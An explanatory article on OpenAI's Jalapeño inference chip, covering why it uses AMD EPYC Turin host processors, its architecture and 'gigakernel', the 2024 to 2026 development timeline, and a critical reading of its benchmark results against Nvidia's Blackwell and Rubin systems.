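# OpenAI's choice of AMD EPYC "Turin" host processors for its Jalapeño inference chips

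## What did OpenAI disclose about the processors beside its Jalapeño chips?

Jalapeño is a chip that OpenAI designed to run language models in its data centres. The servers around it also contain general-purpose AMD processors from the EPYC 9005 series, code-named "Turin". In *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts*, published on the technology site Tom's Hardware on 2 October 2026, Roach (2026) reported that Richard Ho, OpenAI's vice-president of hardware, called the choice "pragmatic". Nvidia sells a rival server processor, Vera, both with its own AI chips and separately. Ho considered the "standalone" version "a little bit behind" in maturity.

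Inference is running a trained model to produce answers. Training comes earlier and sets the model's weights, the numbers that inference uses. Both consist largely of multiplying big arrays of numbers, and an accelerator is a chip that does this arithmetic much faster than an ordinary processor. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which handle training, inference and other tasks. Jalapeño is a more specialized accelerator, an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) designed for inference on large language models. It is not limited to OpenAI's own models. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, saw the chip run models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot.

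An accelerator like Jalapeño cannot run a server by itself. A host CPU, the same general sort of processor that runs websites and databases, starts the machine and runs its operating system. It also reads the model's weights from storage, receives requests from the network, hands work to the accelerators, sends back the answers and detects chip failures. OpenAI has tried to limit this dependence. According to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, the program that runs on the chip contains the whole loop that generates an answer, so the CPU has to step in less often. But the chip still connects to a host through PCIe, the standard link between a CPU and the devices attached to it.

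The competing host CPUs fall into two families with different instruction sets, the machine languages that processors execute. AMD's and Intel's server processors use x86, while Vera uses Arm. Software compiled for one will not run directly on the other, which is one reason changing the host CPU can involve more than replacing hardware.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 24 June 2026 that it had designed the chip, that Broadcom had implemented it and supplied the networking, and that Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, had contributed expertise in boards, racks and whole systems. Broadcom turns other companies' designs into manufacturable silicon and also makes its own network chips. Shan and colleagues describe the basic unit as a pair of racks. One rack holds 16 trays of eight Jalapeño chips, and the other holds 16 host trays with two Turin processors each, for a total of 128 accelerators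 and 32 CPUs.

### How the choice of Turin became public

OpenAI itself has written little about these processors. The June announcement names Broadcom and Celestica but no CPU supplier. The same goes for OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the 25 August post that gave the chip's benchmark scores. Ho and two colleagues also presented Jalapeño at Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers, where they treated the host rack as part of the product. ServeTheHome's live notes from the session, *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), mention the "host and accelerator rack pair" but no maker for the host half.

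Shan and colleagues, who write for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, named AMD as the processors' maker in an article on 25 August. OpenAI had invited the firm to its labs to examine and test the Jalapeño chip. They report that each host has two "Turin-class" AMD EPYC processors and 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, or ordinary server memory. "Turin-class" does not identify the exact model, because the EPYC 9005 series includes many models with very different core counts and prices.

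Readers may fairly question how far to trust the article, since it depended on an invitation from OpenAI, which supplied all the performance figures. There is little reason to doubt the identity of the host processor, though. OpenAI had no obvious reason to mislead its guests about a part it buys from another company, and Ho later discussed the same processor with Tom's Hardware.

That conversation produced several articles. *OpenAI Jalapeño design interview transcript* (Roach and Ahmed, 2026), published on 28 September, is an interview with Ho about the use of AI in designing the chip. The October report on Turin followed four days later and probably draws on the same interview. Its summary line mistakenly gives the name of OpenAI's hardware chief as "Robert" Ho. The September transcript has "Richard", and OpenAI (2026) lists Richard Ho as its VP of Hardware on its forum.

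The technology site ITHome summarised the October report in Chinese a day later and gave a fuller account of the reasons, in IT之家's *OpenAI自研Jalapeño ASIC量产部署，因“务实”选择AMD Turin主机* (2026). According to ITHome, Ho said that Turin performs strongly and already covers everything Jalapeño needs. OpenAI's partners also knew the platform well, which would help speed up deployment. The team had decided at the design stage to remove risk where it could and to get the chip into use quickly. It wanted to be aggressive about performance and cost, while the choice of platform had to fit how it already made engineering decisions.

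The Chinese version summarizes an English report of an interview, so its exact wording is not reliable, but its gist agrees with the word "pragmatic". It applies the remark about maturity to Nvidia's new Vera CPU in general, whereas the headline of the original report at Tom's Hardware limits it to "Vera standalone". Ho's criticism therefore concerned Vera as a separate product for other companies' servers, not the systems in which Nvidia combines Vera with its own Rubin GPUs.

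### What the 1.5 terabytes refer to

Shan and colleagues write, "Each host houses two Turin-class AMD EPYC CPUs with 1.5TB of DRAM". The 1.5 terabytes could be the total for the two-processor server or the amount for each processor.

The 1.5 terabytes of memory is more likely the total for each host than the amount for each processor. The sentence goes on to list solid-state drives, which are parts of a server rather than a processor, and the memory seems to belong to the same list. IT之家 also attributes the 1.5 terabytes to the host. Each processor would then have about 750 gigabytes, and a full rack of 16 hosts would have 24 terabytes. If the figure applies to each processor, both amounts double.

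A Turin processor has twelve memory channels, so a two-processor server with one module per channel takes 24 modules. That would give 1.5 terabytes per server with 64-gigabyte modules, or 3 terabytes with 128-gigabyte modules. Both module sizes are common, so module size does not settle the matter.

Each Jalapeño chip carries 216 gibibytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory inside an accelerator's package, according to specifications recorded by ServeTheHome. The eight chips that one host serves therefore have about 1.7 tebibytes in total. A host with 1.5 terabytes of memory could not hold a complete copy of their contents, but 3 terabytes would be more than enough.

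The sentence also ends with "per rack", which is almost certainly a mistake for "per tray". Read literally, it means that 16 servers share four small drives. If the memory were also a total for the rack, each server would have less than 100 gigabytes, under half of what a single Jalapeño chip carries.

### From first design to deployment

The main dates are these:

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
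| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts design work and begins to hire the team | Shan and colleagues |
| November 2025 | Tape-out: OpenAI releases the finished design to the factory | Shan and colleagues |
| 24 June 2026 | OpenAI and Broadcom unveil Jalapeño, with samples running in the lab | OpenAI |
| 25 August 2026 | OpenAI publishes its first results, and SemiAnalysis names the Turin hosts | OpenAI; Shan and colleagues |
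| 2 October 2026 | Tom's Hardware reports Ho's reasons for choosing Turin | Roach |

OpenAI advertises a shorter development time than the first two rows suggest. It counts nine months from initial design to tape-out, while Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring. In *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*, a September interview with Ho, Lorica (2026) mentioned hearing nine, 16 and 19 months. The first two figures are compatible because they have different starting points. ServeTheHome counts the nine months from the first RTL, the code in which engineers describe a chip's circuits, which would put the start in about February 2025. In its June announcement, OpenAI also used the phrase "from design to production in nine months", which is misleading because tape-out comes before production, and OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production in August.

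The accounts of what happened after tape-out are less consistent. According to a slide at Hot Chips, OpenAI's coding model Codex was running on the chip in early 2026. Shan and colleagues write that by late August the team had spent only three months bringing up silicon, which points to a start in May. Perhaps "early" was meant loosely. None of these accounts includes the date when OpenAI decided to use Turin, which would help in judging what alternatives it had.

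The October headline describes the chips as "deployed" alongside Turin hosts, and IT之家's headline refers to deployment in mass production, but statements from five weeks earlier suggest that large-scale use was still some way off. OpenAI wrote then that it planned to begin deploying the chip in its own infrastructure by the end of the year. Shan and colleagues reported at the same time that OpenAI had only engineering samples, that the first production token (a word or fragment of a word in a model's output) was "coming soon", and that production would increase gradually over 2027, with most of the output late in that year.

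In June, OpenAI intended to have Jalapeño answering customers' queries later in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip*. Broadcom expected the first commercial use, at Microsoft and other partners, by the end of the year, and OpenAI expected significant volume in 2027. By August, the forecast was for a limited number of systems in 2026 and more capacity in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*.

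All this is consistent with a modest deployment in October. Shan and colleagues mention that OpenAI was collecting reliability data with data-centre partners and was due to continue through January, so some machines may well have been outside the lab by the autumn. Alternatively, the headline may mean only that Turin is the host processor in any system that uses a Jalapeño chip. Neither reading supports mass deployment.

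The phrase "internal use", which appears in several of the reports, is also confusing because it concerns who owns the chips. Roach (2026), in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*, reported that OpenAI keeps the chips for its own services and does not sell them, though the company leaves open a wider release later. A chip reserved for internal use could still answer a customer's question in ChatGPT, so we can't tell from IT之家's description of the chips as internally deployed whether they were serving the public or only OpenAI's engineers.

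By early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have announced that Jalapeño was handling customers' requests. The latest report, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy*, cites people familiar with talks between OpenAI and SB Energy, which the Japanese investment group SoftBank controls. The talks concerned putting about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips in a data centre that OpenAI will lease from SB Energy. Reuters' *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* (2026) relayed the report on 2 December. That would be three times the 100 megawatts that Shan and colleagues gave in August as OpenAI's next goal for the chip.

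## How does Jalapeño work, and how well has it performed?

Plans for Jalapeño are measured in megawatts because electricity limits how much computing OpenAI can run more than money or floor space does, according to Shan and colleagues. OpenAI therefore wanted a chip that produces many tokens per watt. It also wanted quick answers, but the two aims conflict on existing hardware.

The conflict arises because a language model produces an answer in two phases. During prefill, the model can process thousands of prompt tokens together. The chip fetches a weight from memory once and uses it thousands of times, so the speed of the arithmetic is the limit. During decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip has to fetch weights again, along with the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text. One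 user's next token needs little arithmetic, so the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for memory.

Operators reduce this waste by answering many users in one batch, because a single fetch of the weights then produces a token for each user. Larger batches yield more tokens per watt, but each user waits longer for the next token. An inference system's performance is therefore a curve that runs from slow, efficient service to faster but less efficient service.

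Speculative decoding is another remedy. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. OpenAI's Hot Chips slides, as recorded by ServeTheHome, showed up to eight tokens per pass. The draft model adds a difficulty because it works on tiny batches, where any small delay matters.

### Keeping data close to the arithmetic

A rack of 128 Jalapeño chips can read almost two petabytes per second from memory. OpenAI calculated at Hot Chips that bandwidth on this scale would allow 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second for a single user, even without speculative decoding, but acknowledged that the real system falls well short. Some of the shortfall comes from the time data takes to cross a chip and the time cores spend waiting for one another.

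OpenAI tried to shorten these delays by dividing the chip into slices. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the chip has 64 core slices, each paired with its own slice of HBM. That works out to about 3.4 gibibytes of memory and 240 gigabytes per second of bandwidth for each. A core reaches its own HBM slice by a short path with a predictable delay. On a GPU, memory requests pass through a larger shared system, and programmers hide the longer delays by giving each core more work at a time. This works well only for big batches, so the slices should help most when OpenAI wants to answer a few users very fast.

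The arrangement depends on software placing the weights and the KV cache where the cores will need them. Cores that each multiply part of a matrix must still exchange data to combine their partial results. Jalapeño has a dedicated low-latency network for these common exchanges and a more flexible general network for other traffic. Programmers know most of the exchanges in advance, so the chip can often carry them out while calculating something else.

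The matrix unit in each core is a systolic array, a grid of multipliers through which data flows in step. The weights stay in place while the inputs move past them, as in Google's AI chip, the TPU. But Jalapeño's arrays accept smaller matrices than the TPU's do, so they waste less capacity on models whose dimensions do not fit a large grid.

Most accelerators let software move data explicitly into small local memories. Jalapeño's cores instead use a cache, and the hardware has to fetch data before the program requests it. Shan and colleagues consider this less predictable and harder to reason about, but expect Codex to find good code for each case by trial and measurement. They call the software "already proven", while TechInsights considers its maturity a weak point. TechInsights' judgement seems better, because OpenAI listed "maturing the software" among its remaining tasks in August, and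 each new family of models still needs new kernels, the small programs that carry out the chip's calculations. This work can go quickly, though, since OpenAI got three models that were not in its original plan running well within two months.

### One pool of chips for both phases

Operators of Nvidia and AMD systems often split inference between two groups of chips. One group processes the prompts (prefill) and sends the KV cache over the network to the other, which generates the answers (decode). OpenAI runs both phases on the same Jalapeño chips. Shan and colleagues were surprised by this, because GPUs gain a lot from the split even when both groups use the same model of GPU.

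OpenAI's main argument for a single pool is that traffic changes. Suppose an operator assigns 64 of 128 chips to prefill and 64 to decode, and users then send longer prompts until prefill makes up three quarters of the work. The prefill chips become the bottleneck. The decode chips have only a third as much to do, so about 43 of them, a third of the rack, sit idle while requests queue. The operator can reassign chips if they are identical, but has to keep doing so as traffic changes. Idle chips also draw power, and sending the KV cache from one group to the other takes more time and energy as prompts grow. In a single pool, the cache stays where it is, and Jalapeño switches off the parts of the chip that a phase does not need.

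But a chip that does both jobs always has some circuits that the current phase doesn't use. Separate groups can be more efficient when demand is large, steady and predictable, and Shan and colleagues add that moving some cached data may be worth the power if it keeps more hardware busy. The mix of new prompts, reused text and output has changed a great deal as people moved from chatbots to reasoning models and then to agents, so even a company with OpenAI's traffic may struggle to predict its demand. OpenAI will presumably want to run these chips for years, which makes the single pool a reasonable hedge against another such change.

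### Specifications, and which version they describe

The table combines the specifications from ServeTheHome and Tom's Hardware. The figures for 128 chips are simple multiples of those for one.

| | One chip | One rack (128 chips) | Largest system (2,048 chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic in MXFP4 | 13.4 PFLOP/s | 1.7 EFLOP/s | 27 EFLOP/s |
| HBM4 capacity | 216 GiB | 27 TiB | 432 TiB |
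| HBM4 bandwidth | 15.4 TB/s | 2 PB/s | 32 PB/s |
| Package power rating | 700 W | 90 kW | 1.4 MW |

One PFLOP/s is a million billion calculations per second, and an EFLOP/s is a thousand times more. The MXFP4 format stores each number in four bits, with a scale factor shared by a block of numbers. In the eight-bit version, MXFP8, the chip reaches 3.4 PFLOP/s, about a quarter of its MXFP4 speed, so its headline speed applies only to models that tolerate four-bit arithmetic.

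Both of the larger groups are scale-up domains, sets of chips with links fast enough to work together on one model. Each chip can exchange 600 gigabytes per second with others in its rack and 200 gigabytes per second across the 16 racks of the largest system. The faster links suit tensor parallelism, which divides every matrix among several chips that must constantly combine their results. The slower links suit expert parallelism, in which chips hold different "experts", parts of a model that each process only some tokens. Shan and colleagues put this networking at about 10 percent of the system's cost and regard it as an inexpensive way to prepare for much larger models. The largest test they describe split a model 32 ways within one rack, so there is no published result for the 2,048-chip domain.

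The 13.4 PFLOP/s figure may not describe the chips that OpenAI tested. The August results came from A0, the first version of the silicon. Shan and colleagues give 13.4 as the speed of B0, a revision that was then in the factory and that they expected to deliver about 25 percent more performance per watt. ServeTheHome lists the same number without naming a version. Tom's Hardware reports that the chips in the lab ran at 1.70 gigahertz and that OpenAI planned to reach 1.80. If the 13.4 figure assumes the higher clock, the tested chips peaked at about 12.7 PFLOP/s. The clock accounts for only 6 percent, so most of B0's improvement would have to come from elsewhere. The reports do not specify which version the memory figures and power rating describe.

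### The August benchmark results

OpenAI tested Jalapeño on InferenceX, a public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000. Testers vary the number of simultaneous requests to measure the tradeoff between efficiency and speed. The comparison systems were Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, which use Blackwell GPUs, the generation before Rubin.

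OpenAI divided each system's throughput by the package power ratings of its accelerators: 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for GB200 and 1,400 for GB300. These are the results, with Jalapeño's number first in each pair:

| Model and comparison system | Peak throughput (tokens/s per kW) | Shortest time for a whole request | Fastest output for one user (tokens/s) | Throughput at the Nvidia system's fastest speed (tokens/s per kW) |
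|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, GB200 | 85,448 vs 44,960 (1.9×) | 1.03 vs 1.80 s | 1,459 vs 535 | 22,935 vs 427 (54×) |
| DeepSeek R1, GB300 | 19,641 vs 11,781 (1.7×) | 1.65 vs 5.99 s | 700 vs 169 | 12,258 vs 118 (104×) |
| Kimi K2.5, GB300 | 18,195 vs 11,862 (1.5×) | 1.56 vs 5.31 s | 694 vs 182 | 6,744 vs 120 (56×) |

OpenAI labels the throughput "mixed", which appears to mean that it counts prompt and answer tokens together. If so, roughly eight of every nine tokens in these figures are prompt tokens.

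The ratios in the last column are so large because of the speed at which OpenAI compared the systems. To reach 535 tokens per second on GPT-OSS, the GB200 system has to devote a whole group of GPUs to one request at a time, which cuts its efficiency from 44,960 to 427, a factor of 105. That speed is far below Jalapeño's limit, so Jalapeño can still serve many users at once, and its efficiency is only 3.7 times below its peak. Multiplying Jalapeño's 1.9-fold lead at peak efficiency by 105 and dividing by 3.7 gives the ratio of 54. On each of the other two models, the GB300's efficiency falls roughly 100-fold.

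The calculation is correct, but an operator would rarely run a GB200 or GB300 at that setting, so replacing one is unlikely to bring a fiftyfold saving. The ratio could also change considerably, because better software can make the Nvidia systems' fastest setting much faster. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe a program called TileRT that runs the whole decode process as one continuous kernel. On a server with Nvidia's B200, another Blackwell GPU, it reached up to 500 tokens per second for one user on GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters, about three times the earlier speed. Jalapeño's 1.5- to 1.9-fold lead at peak throughput is a safer guide to its savings in bulk work, and its shorter request times are a better measure of its advantage for users who want fast responses.

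The power ratings are less open to doubt. Jalapeño's sustained draw stayed at or below 550 watts, so dividing its performance by its 700-watt rating did not overstate its efficiency, though OpenAI gave no measured draw for the Nvidia chips. The ratings exclude hosts, networks and cooling. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* quotes an estimate from OpenAI's appendix that includes them, and by that estimate the GB300 still uses about twice as much power per accelerator as Jalapeño.

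Speculative decoding further complicates the comparison. Jalapeño ran without it in every test, producing one token per pass of the model. OpenAI labels its three main comparisons "STP", for single-token prediction. ServeTheHome's description of the Nvidia baselines as using multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding, fits only a separate test on DeepSeek R1. In that test, Jalapeño's lead narrowed to about 1.5-fold in peak efficiency and 2.2-fold in request time when the GB300 used multi-token prediction. SemiAnalysis's headline chart also compares single-token Jalapeño with rivals using multi-token prediction, which favours the rivals.

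OpenAI forecasts that multi-token prediction will make Jalapeño another three to five times faster at the same efficiency. On the GB300, the narrowing of the gap from 3.6-fold to 2.2-fold implies that whole requests became about 1.6 times faster, although part of each request is prefill, which speculative decoding does not speed up.

### How far SemiAnalysis could check the results

The numbers came from OpenAI, and Shan and colleagues did not run the full benchmark suite themselves. They did watch the InferenceX runs in the lab and confirmed that the models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, matched those on Nvidia chips. The matching scores rule out the simplest way to cheat, gaining speed by degrading the answers.

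They also point out that none of the three models was at the frontier by August. Nvidia and AMD had already published results on larger and newer models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, and newer models are generally harder to get running on a new chip. Shan and colleagues reply that the tested models "aren't exactly small either", which is fair for Kimi K2.5 at a trillion parameters, though Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. OpenAI reports that Jalapeño's advantage was larger on OpenAI's own frontier models, but it published no figures.

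Software changes more than doubled throughput at some speeds in under two weeks, so the August numbers probably understate what the same chips can do now.

### Blackwell or Rubin?

Shan and colleagues call the comparison with Blackwell "somewhat incomplete and unfair". Jalapeño and Rubin both use HBM4, while the Blackwell systems use an older generation of memory. Rubin systems were also starting to reach customers in August, when OpenAI had only engineering samples of its chip.

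Rubin and Jalapeño have similar rated performance per watt. One Rubin compute die delivers 17.5 PFLOP/s in Nvidia's own four-bit format and is rated at 900 to 1,150 watts, depending on the configuration. That is 15 to 19 TFLOP/s per watt, compared with 19 for Jalapeño.

To compare measured performance, Shan and colleagues used results that the cloud company CoreWeave published in July from an early Rubin rack running DeepSeek R1. They report that Jalapeño without speculative decoding produced more output tokens per megawatt than Rubin did with it, and almost the same number per dollar. They defend the comparison by arguing that both systems were immature and that OpenAI finished its design a month after Nvidia.

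The evidence for Rubin in this comparison is weak, however. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, explain that CoreWeave used a pre-production rack and that SemiAnalysis had not verified the numbers. CoreWeave called them a starting point. In these results, Rubin's output per megawatt is nearly twice the GB300's at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about four times the GB300's at around 200. At 300 the ratio rises to 5.4, which Ibarra and colleagues attribute to the GB300 reaching the limit of its workable speed, the same effect that produced OpenAI's fiftyfold figures.

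Rubin's near-doubling at low speeds is larger than Jalapeño's 1.5-fold lead over the GB300 with multi-token prediction. The two ratios are only roughly comparable because they use different measures of power and throughput, but they suggest that any advantage Jalapeño has over Rubin is in fast service. For slow bulk work, Rubin may well be at least as efficient.

### Tests with longer, agent-like work

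Much of what these systems do no longer resembles a single prompt of 8,000 tokens. A coding agent works through many turns, calls other programs, and sends back a growing history each time. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a benchmark that replays such sessions, with contexts of up to a million tokens. The benchmark tests how well a system routes requests, reuses text it has already processed, and moves KV caches out of HBM when they no longer fit. Much of that work involves the host CPU and its memory, so the August results are poor evidence of how well Turin performs as a host processor.

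Nvidia has since published Rubin results on this kind of work. In a preview on AgentX, Nvidia measured up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 160 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result. In November, NVIDIA (2026) reported more than 10 times the GB300's throughput per kilowatt on Kimi K3 in MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark from the MLCommons industry consortium. In those sessions, the median context grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th.

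The MLPerf figure again depends on where the older system reaches its capacity limit. Both systems had to deliver at least 50 tokens per second to each user. The GB300 system met that target with 48 requests on 48 accelerators, while Rubin handled 1,024 requests on 32. The Rubin results are provisional, pending MLCommons' review, but they make the July figures a poor baseline for Rubin, especially on long contexts, where its larger and faster memory matters more.

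Jalapeño might also benefit from long contexts, because it has about twice as much HBM per watt of rated power as a Rubin package at its lowest power setting. But there appears to be no published AgentX result for it. On 5 November, *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) named Jalapeño among the chips with InferenceX results, but the article's new AgentX scores were for Google's TPUv7. SemiAnalysis had published the first third-party single-turn results for the TPUv7 only in September, so two months can be enough to go from single-turn to AgentX results. However, Google has outside customers asking for such results, while OpenAI uses Jalapeño only internally and has less reason to publish them.

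## What does the host CPU do while a model answers?

Long agent sessions give the host CPU a lot of work, and the software determines how much of that work delays the accelerator. In an ordinary GPU server, the host helps produce every token. Jalapeño's software generates tokens without involving the host, which probably leaves the host with the work before and after an answer.

### One request, step by step

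When a user sends a question to a model on a GPU server, a program on the host CPU accepts the connection and reads the message. The host then runs a tokenizer, which splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a number.

Next, the host checks whether the server already has a KV cache for the beginning of the prompt. Many prompts share a long opening, such as an application's instructions or the earlier turns of a conversation, and the model can skip prefill for any part it has already processed. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (Chung, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the usual serving programs, the host must tokenize the whole prompt before it can look for a match.

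A scheduler, also on the host, finds space for the request's KV cache and adds the request to a batch. It revises the batch as answers finish and new requests arrive, often after every token. The host also sends the prompt's token numbers to the accelerator. This transfer is small, only 32 kilobytes for 8,000 tokens at four bytes each.

The accelerator then does the arithmetic, but the host has to start it. *Eliminating Hidden Serialization in Multi-Node Megakernel Communication* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the host puts kernels in a queue and the GPU runs them in order. A naive implementation of a single layer of a model with many experts can require hundreds of short kernels. Nvidia's CUDA Graphs records a sequence of kernels and replays it with one command, but the host still has to issue that command at every decode step. Between steps, the host also checks whether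 the answer has ended. It turns the new tokens back into text and sends the text to the user.

The table compares this with what is known about Jalapeño. "Probably" marks an inference from how the chip's software works.

| Step | Ordinary GPU server | Jalapeño server |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the request and tokenize it | Host | Probably host |
| Look for a cached prompt | Host | Probably host |
| Choose the batch | Host | Not disclosed |
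| Send the prompt to the accelerator | Host | Probably host |
| Start each decode step | Host | Chip |
| Calculate the next token | Accelerator | Chip |
| Turn tokens into text and return it | Host | Probably host |

### How the gigakernel works

A megakernel combines many kernels into one program that stays on the accelerator. OpenAI's version, nicknamed the "gigakernel", contains the on-chip loop that TechInsights described. Shan and colleagues say it reduces CPU overhead and launch time. Because the loop runs on the chip and each step needs the previous token as input, the chip must choose each token itself. The host can start the program once and then supply prompts and collect answers.

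It is less clear whether the host or the chip decides which requests join a batch, as OpenAI's serving program, "Teacup", is internal and the reports don't cover this. Jalapeño could probably do some of this scheduling itself. Its cores include 64-bit scalar units, which suit ordinary program logic, and OpenAI showed Shan and colleagues the chip running the video game *Doom* at 36 frames per second.

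*Blink* (Siavashi, Scazzariello and colleagues, 2026), a research system for Nvidia GPUs, shows that an accelerator can take over scheduling too. The host loads the model at startup and then has no further part in inference. A programmable network card receives and tokenizes each request and writes it directly into a list in the GPU's memory. A small program that runs continuously on the GPU scans the list, forms batches, starts the calculations and writes the new tokens back for the card to collect.

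Siavashi and colleagues ran the same model on the same GPU with the same scheduling policy, once with the scheduler on the GPU and once with it on the CPU. Total running time was 16 to 70 percent longer with the scheduler on the CPU, and the increase was greatest for short answers. In the CPU version, the host had to receive the latest tokens and reassemble the batch before starting the next step. Newer serving programs do some of this work while the GPU is still calculating, so the experiment probably overstates what a well-tuned GPU server would gain from moving the scheduler to the GPU.

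Blink goes further than anything reported about Jalapeño, since its network card also handles tokenizing and web traffic. Blink is good evidence that the approach can work, but not that OpenAI's hosts are idle.

A megakernel doesn't necessarily run faster than separate kernels. *Understanding GPU Megakernels* (2026) compared the two on Nvidia's H100 with small batches. When separate kernels could load their data before the previous kernel finished, a decode step took 5.7 percent less time than with one megakernel and about the same time as with another. Internal coordination slowed the megakernels. This comparison covers only the speed of a single step on one GPU, so it doesn't measure the gigakernel's other benefit, which is that the chip doesn't have to return to the host between steps.

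### Why a faster chip suffers more from host delays

The table applies an assumed host delay of 0.2 milliseconds per token to the fastest single-user results that OpenAI published in August.

| Model and system | Time per token | Time with the delay | Increase | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, GB300 | 5.90 ms | 6.10 ms | 3% | 169 → 164 |
| DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño | 1.43 ms | 1.63 ms | 14% | 700 → 614 |
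| GPT-OSS 120B, Jalapeño | 0.69 ms | 0.89 ms | 29% | 1,459 → 1,129 |

The same delay that a GB300 user would hardly notice would reduce Jalapeño's speed on GPT-OSS by more than a fifth. The measured times already include any delays in the tested systems, so the example shows the effect of an additional delay.

The 0.2-millisecond delay is an assumption, and real delays vary widely. Siavashi and colleagues measured 11 to 17 microseconds for the host to launch a recorded sequence of kernels, compared with about 2 microseconds when the GPU launched it. A 17-microsecond delay would add only 2.5 percent to Jalapeño's time on GPT-OSS. Scheduling and communication between programs can take much longer. Chung and colleagues measured an average of 2 to 16 milliseconds of host activity per step on lightly loaded servers. That includes time spent waiting for the next instruction, and some of the activity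 may have overlapped with work on the GPU.

Overlapping the host's work with the accelerator's is also harder when the accelerator is fast. If the host can prepare the next step while the accelerator runs the current one, the user sees no delay as long as the host finishes first. On DeepSeek R1, the host would have 5.90 milliseconds to do this with a GB300 but only 1.43 milliseconds with Jalapeño.

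Speculative decoding could add to these delays. In the example OpenAI showed at Hot Chips, according to ServeTheHome, the draft model runs seven times before the large model checks its output. If the host had to start all eight runs separately, at 0.2 milliseconds each, the delays would total 1.6 milliseconds, which is longer than Jalapeño now takes to produce a token with DeepSeek R1 without speculative decoding. GPU software can avoid some of these separate starts, but a loop that runs on the chip avoids all of them.

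Small models show the same problem on existing hardware, because their steps are short. *Ada-MK* (2026) found that launching kernels took about 14.6 percent of total time for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Models with many experts are vulnerable too, because they do relatively little arithmetic per step. All three models in OpenAI's August tests have many experts.

Host speed therefore matters less with the gigakernel. A CPU that responds 0.1 milliseconds sooner is valuable if the accelerator waits for it at every token, but makes little difference if the accelerator waits only once per request, because a user is unlikely to notice 0.1 milliseconds in an answer that takes a second or more.

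### How much too little CPU can slow a server

Chung and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested what happens when a GPU server has too few CPU cores. They ran three models on four or eight GPUs with vLLM, a widely used serving program. The number of CPU cores ranged from one more than the number of GPUs to eight per GPU. They kept the server busy with a stream of requests of up to 114,000 tokens and measured how long a separate, shorter request waited for its first token.

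With ample cores, the wait was 1.47 to 7.11 times shorter than with the fewest. Some servers with few cores did not respond within 200 seconds. When each of vLLM's main processes had its own core, the wait was still 2.63 times as long, on average, as with ample cores, because the tokenizer runs many threads that compete with those processes.

The time for the GPUs' arithmetic kernels changed by less than 1 percent, but the operations in which GPUs exchange results took 3.47 times as long on average. When one GPU received its instructions late, the others had to wait for it. A model split across 32 Jalapeño chips would risk the same delays if four separate hosts had to start every step on time. With the loop running on the chips, they can coordinate over their own network.

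The gigakernel doesn't remove tokenizing, and a faster accelerator doesn't speed it up. Chung and colleagues found that tokenizing could account for about 80 percent of the wait for the first token when prompts were long and the server had already cached most of their content. In that test, the GPU processed only 256 new tokens per request while the CPU tokenized up to 102,400.

Better software can reduce the number of CPU cores a server needs. Chung and colleagues found that a faster tokenizer let a server with few cores handle a load that had overwhelmed it, though the server still failed at a higher load. Some serving programs are also adopting incremental tokenization, which converts only the new text in a conversation into tokens.

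The cheapest remedy is to buy enough cores. Chung and colleagues warn of measurable slowdowns with fewer than four to eight CPU cores per GPU. At eight cores per accelerator, a Jalapeño tray with eight accelerators would need 64 cores, or 32 in each of the host's two processors. Most Turin models have at least 32.

Jalapeño may need more cores per chip than a GPU does, however, because it handles more requests. At its peak throughput on GPT-OSS, a tray would complete about 53 of the benchmark's requests per second, and the host would have to tokenize prompts at roughly 425,000 tokens per second. Chung and colleagues' heaviest load was about four times that, with 16 requests per second of 114,000 tokens each. A host with plenty of cores should therefore have been able to manage the August benchmark, but long agent sessions could require much more processing.

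Other programs on the host can also slow inference. When Siavashi and colleagues ran a file-compression program on the same CPUs as vLLM, throughput fell from 7,475 to 1,961 tokens per second. Reserving six cores for vLLM helped, but in a separate test with those cores reserved, the compression program still reduced throughput by 16 percent. The programs still shared the processor's cache and memory bandwidth. OpenAI can avoid this by using its Turin hosts only to serve Jalapeño. If it also runs other programs on them, the gigakernel should reduce the slowdown.

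### Hosts and the CPUs that run agents' tools

Much of the recent interest in CPUs for AI concerns the tools that agents use. When an agent searches a database, runs a program or opens a web page, a CPU does the work. This work is separate from the host's job of serving the model, and can require much more processing.

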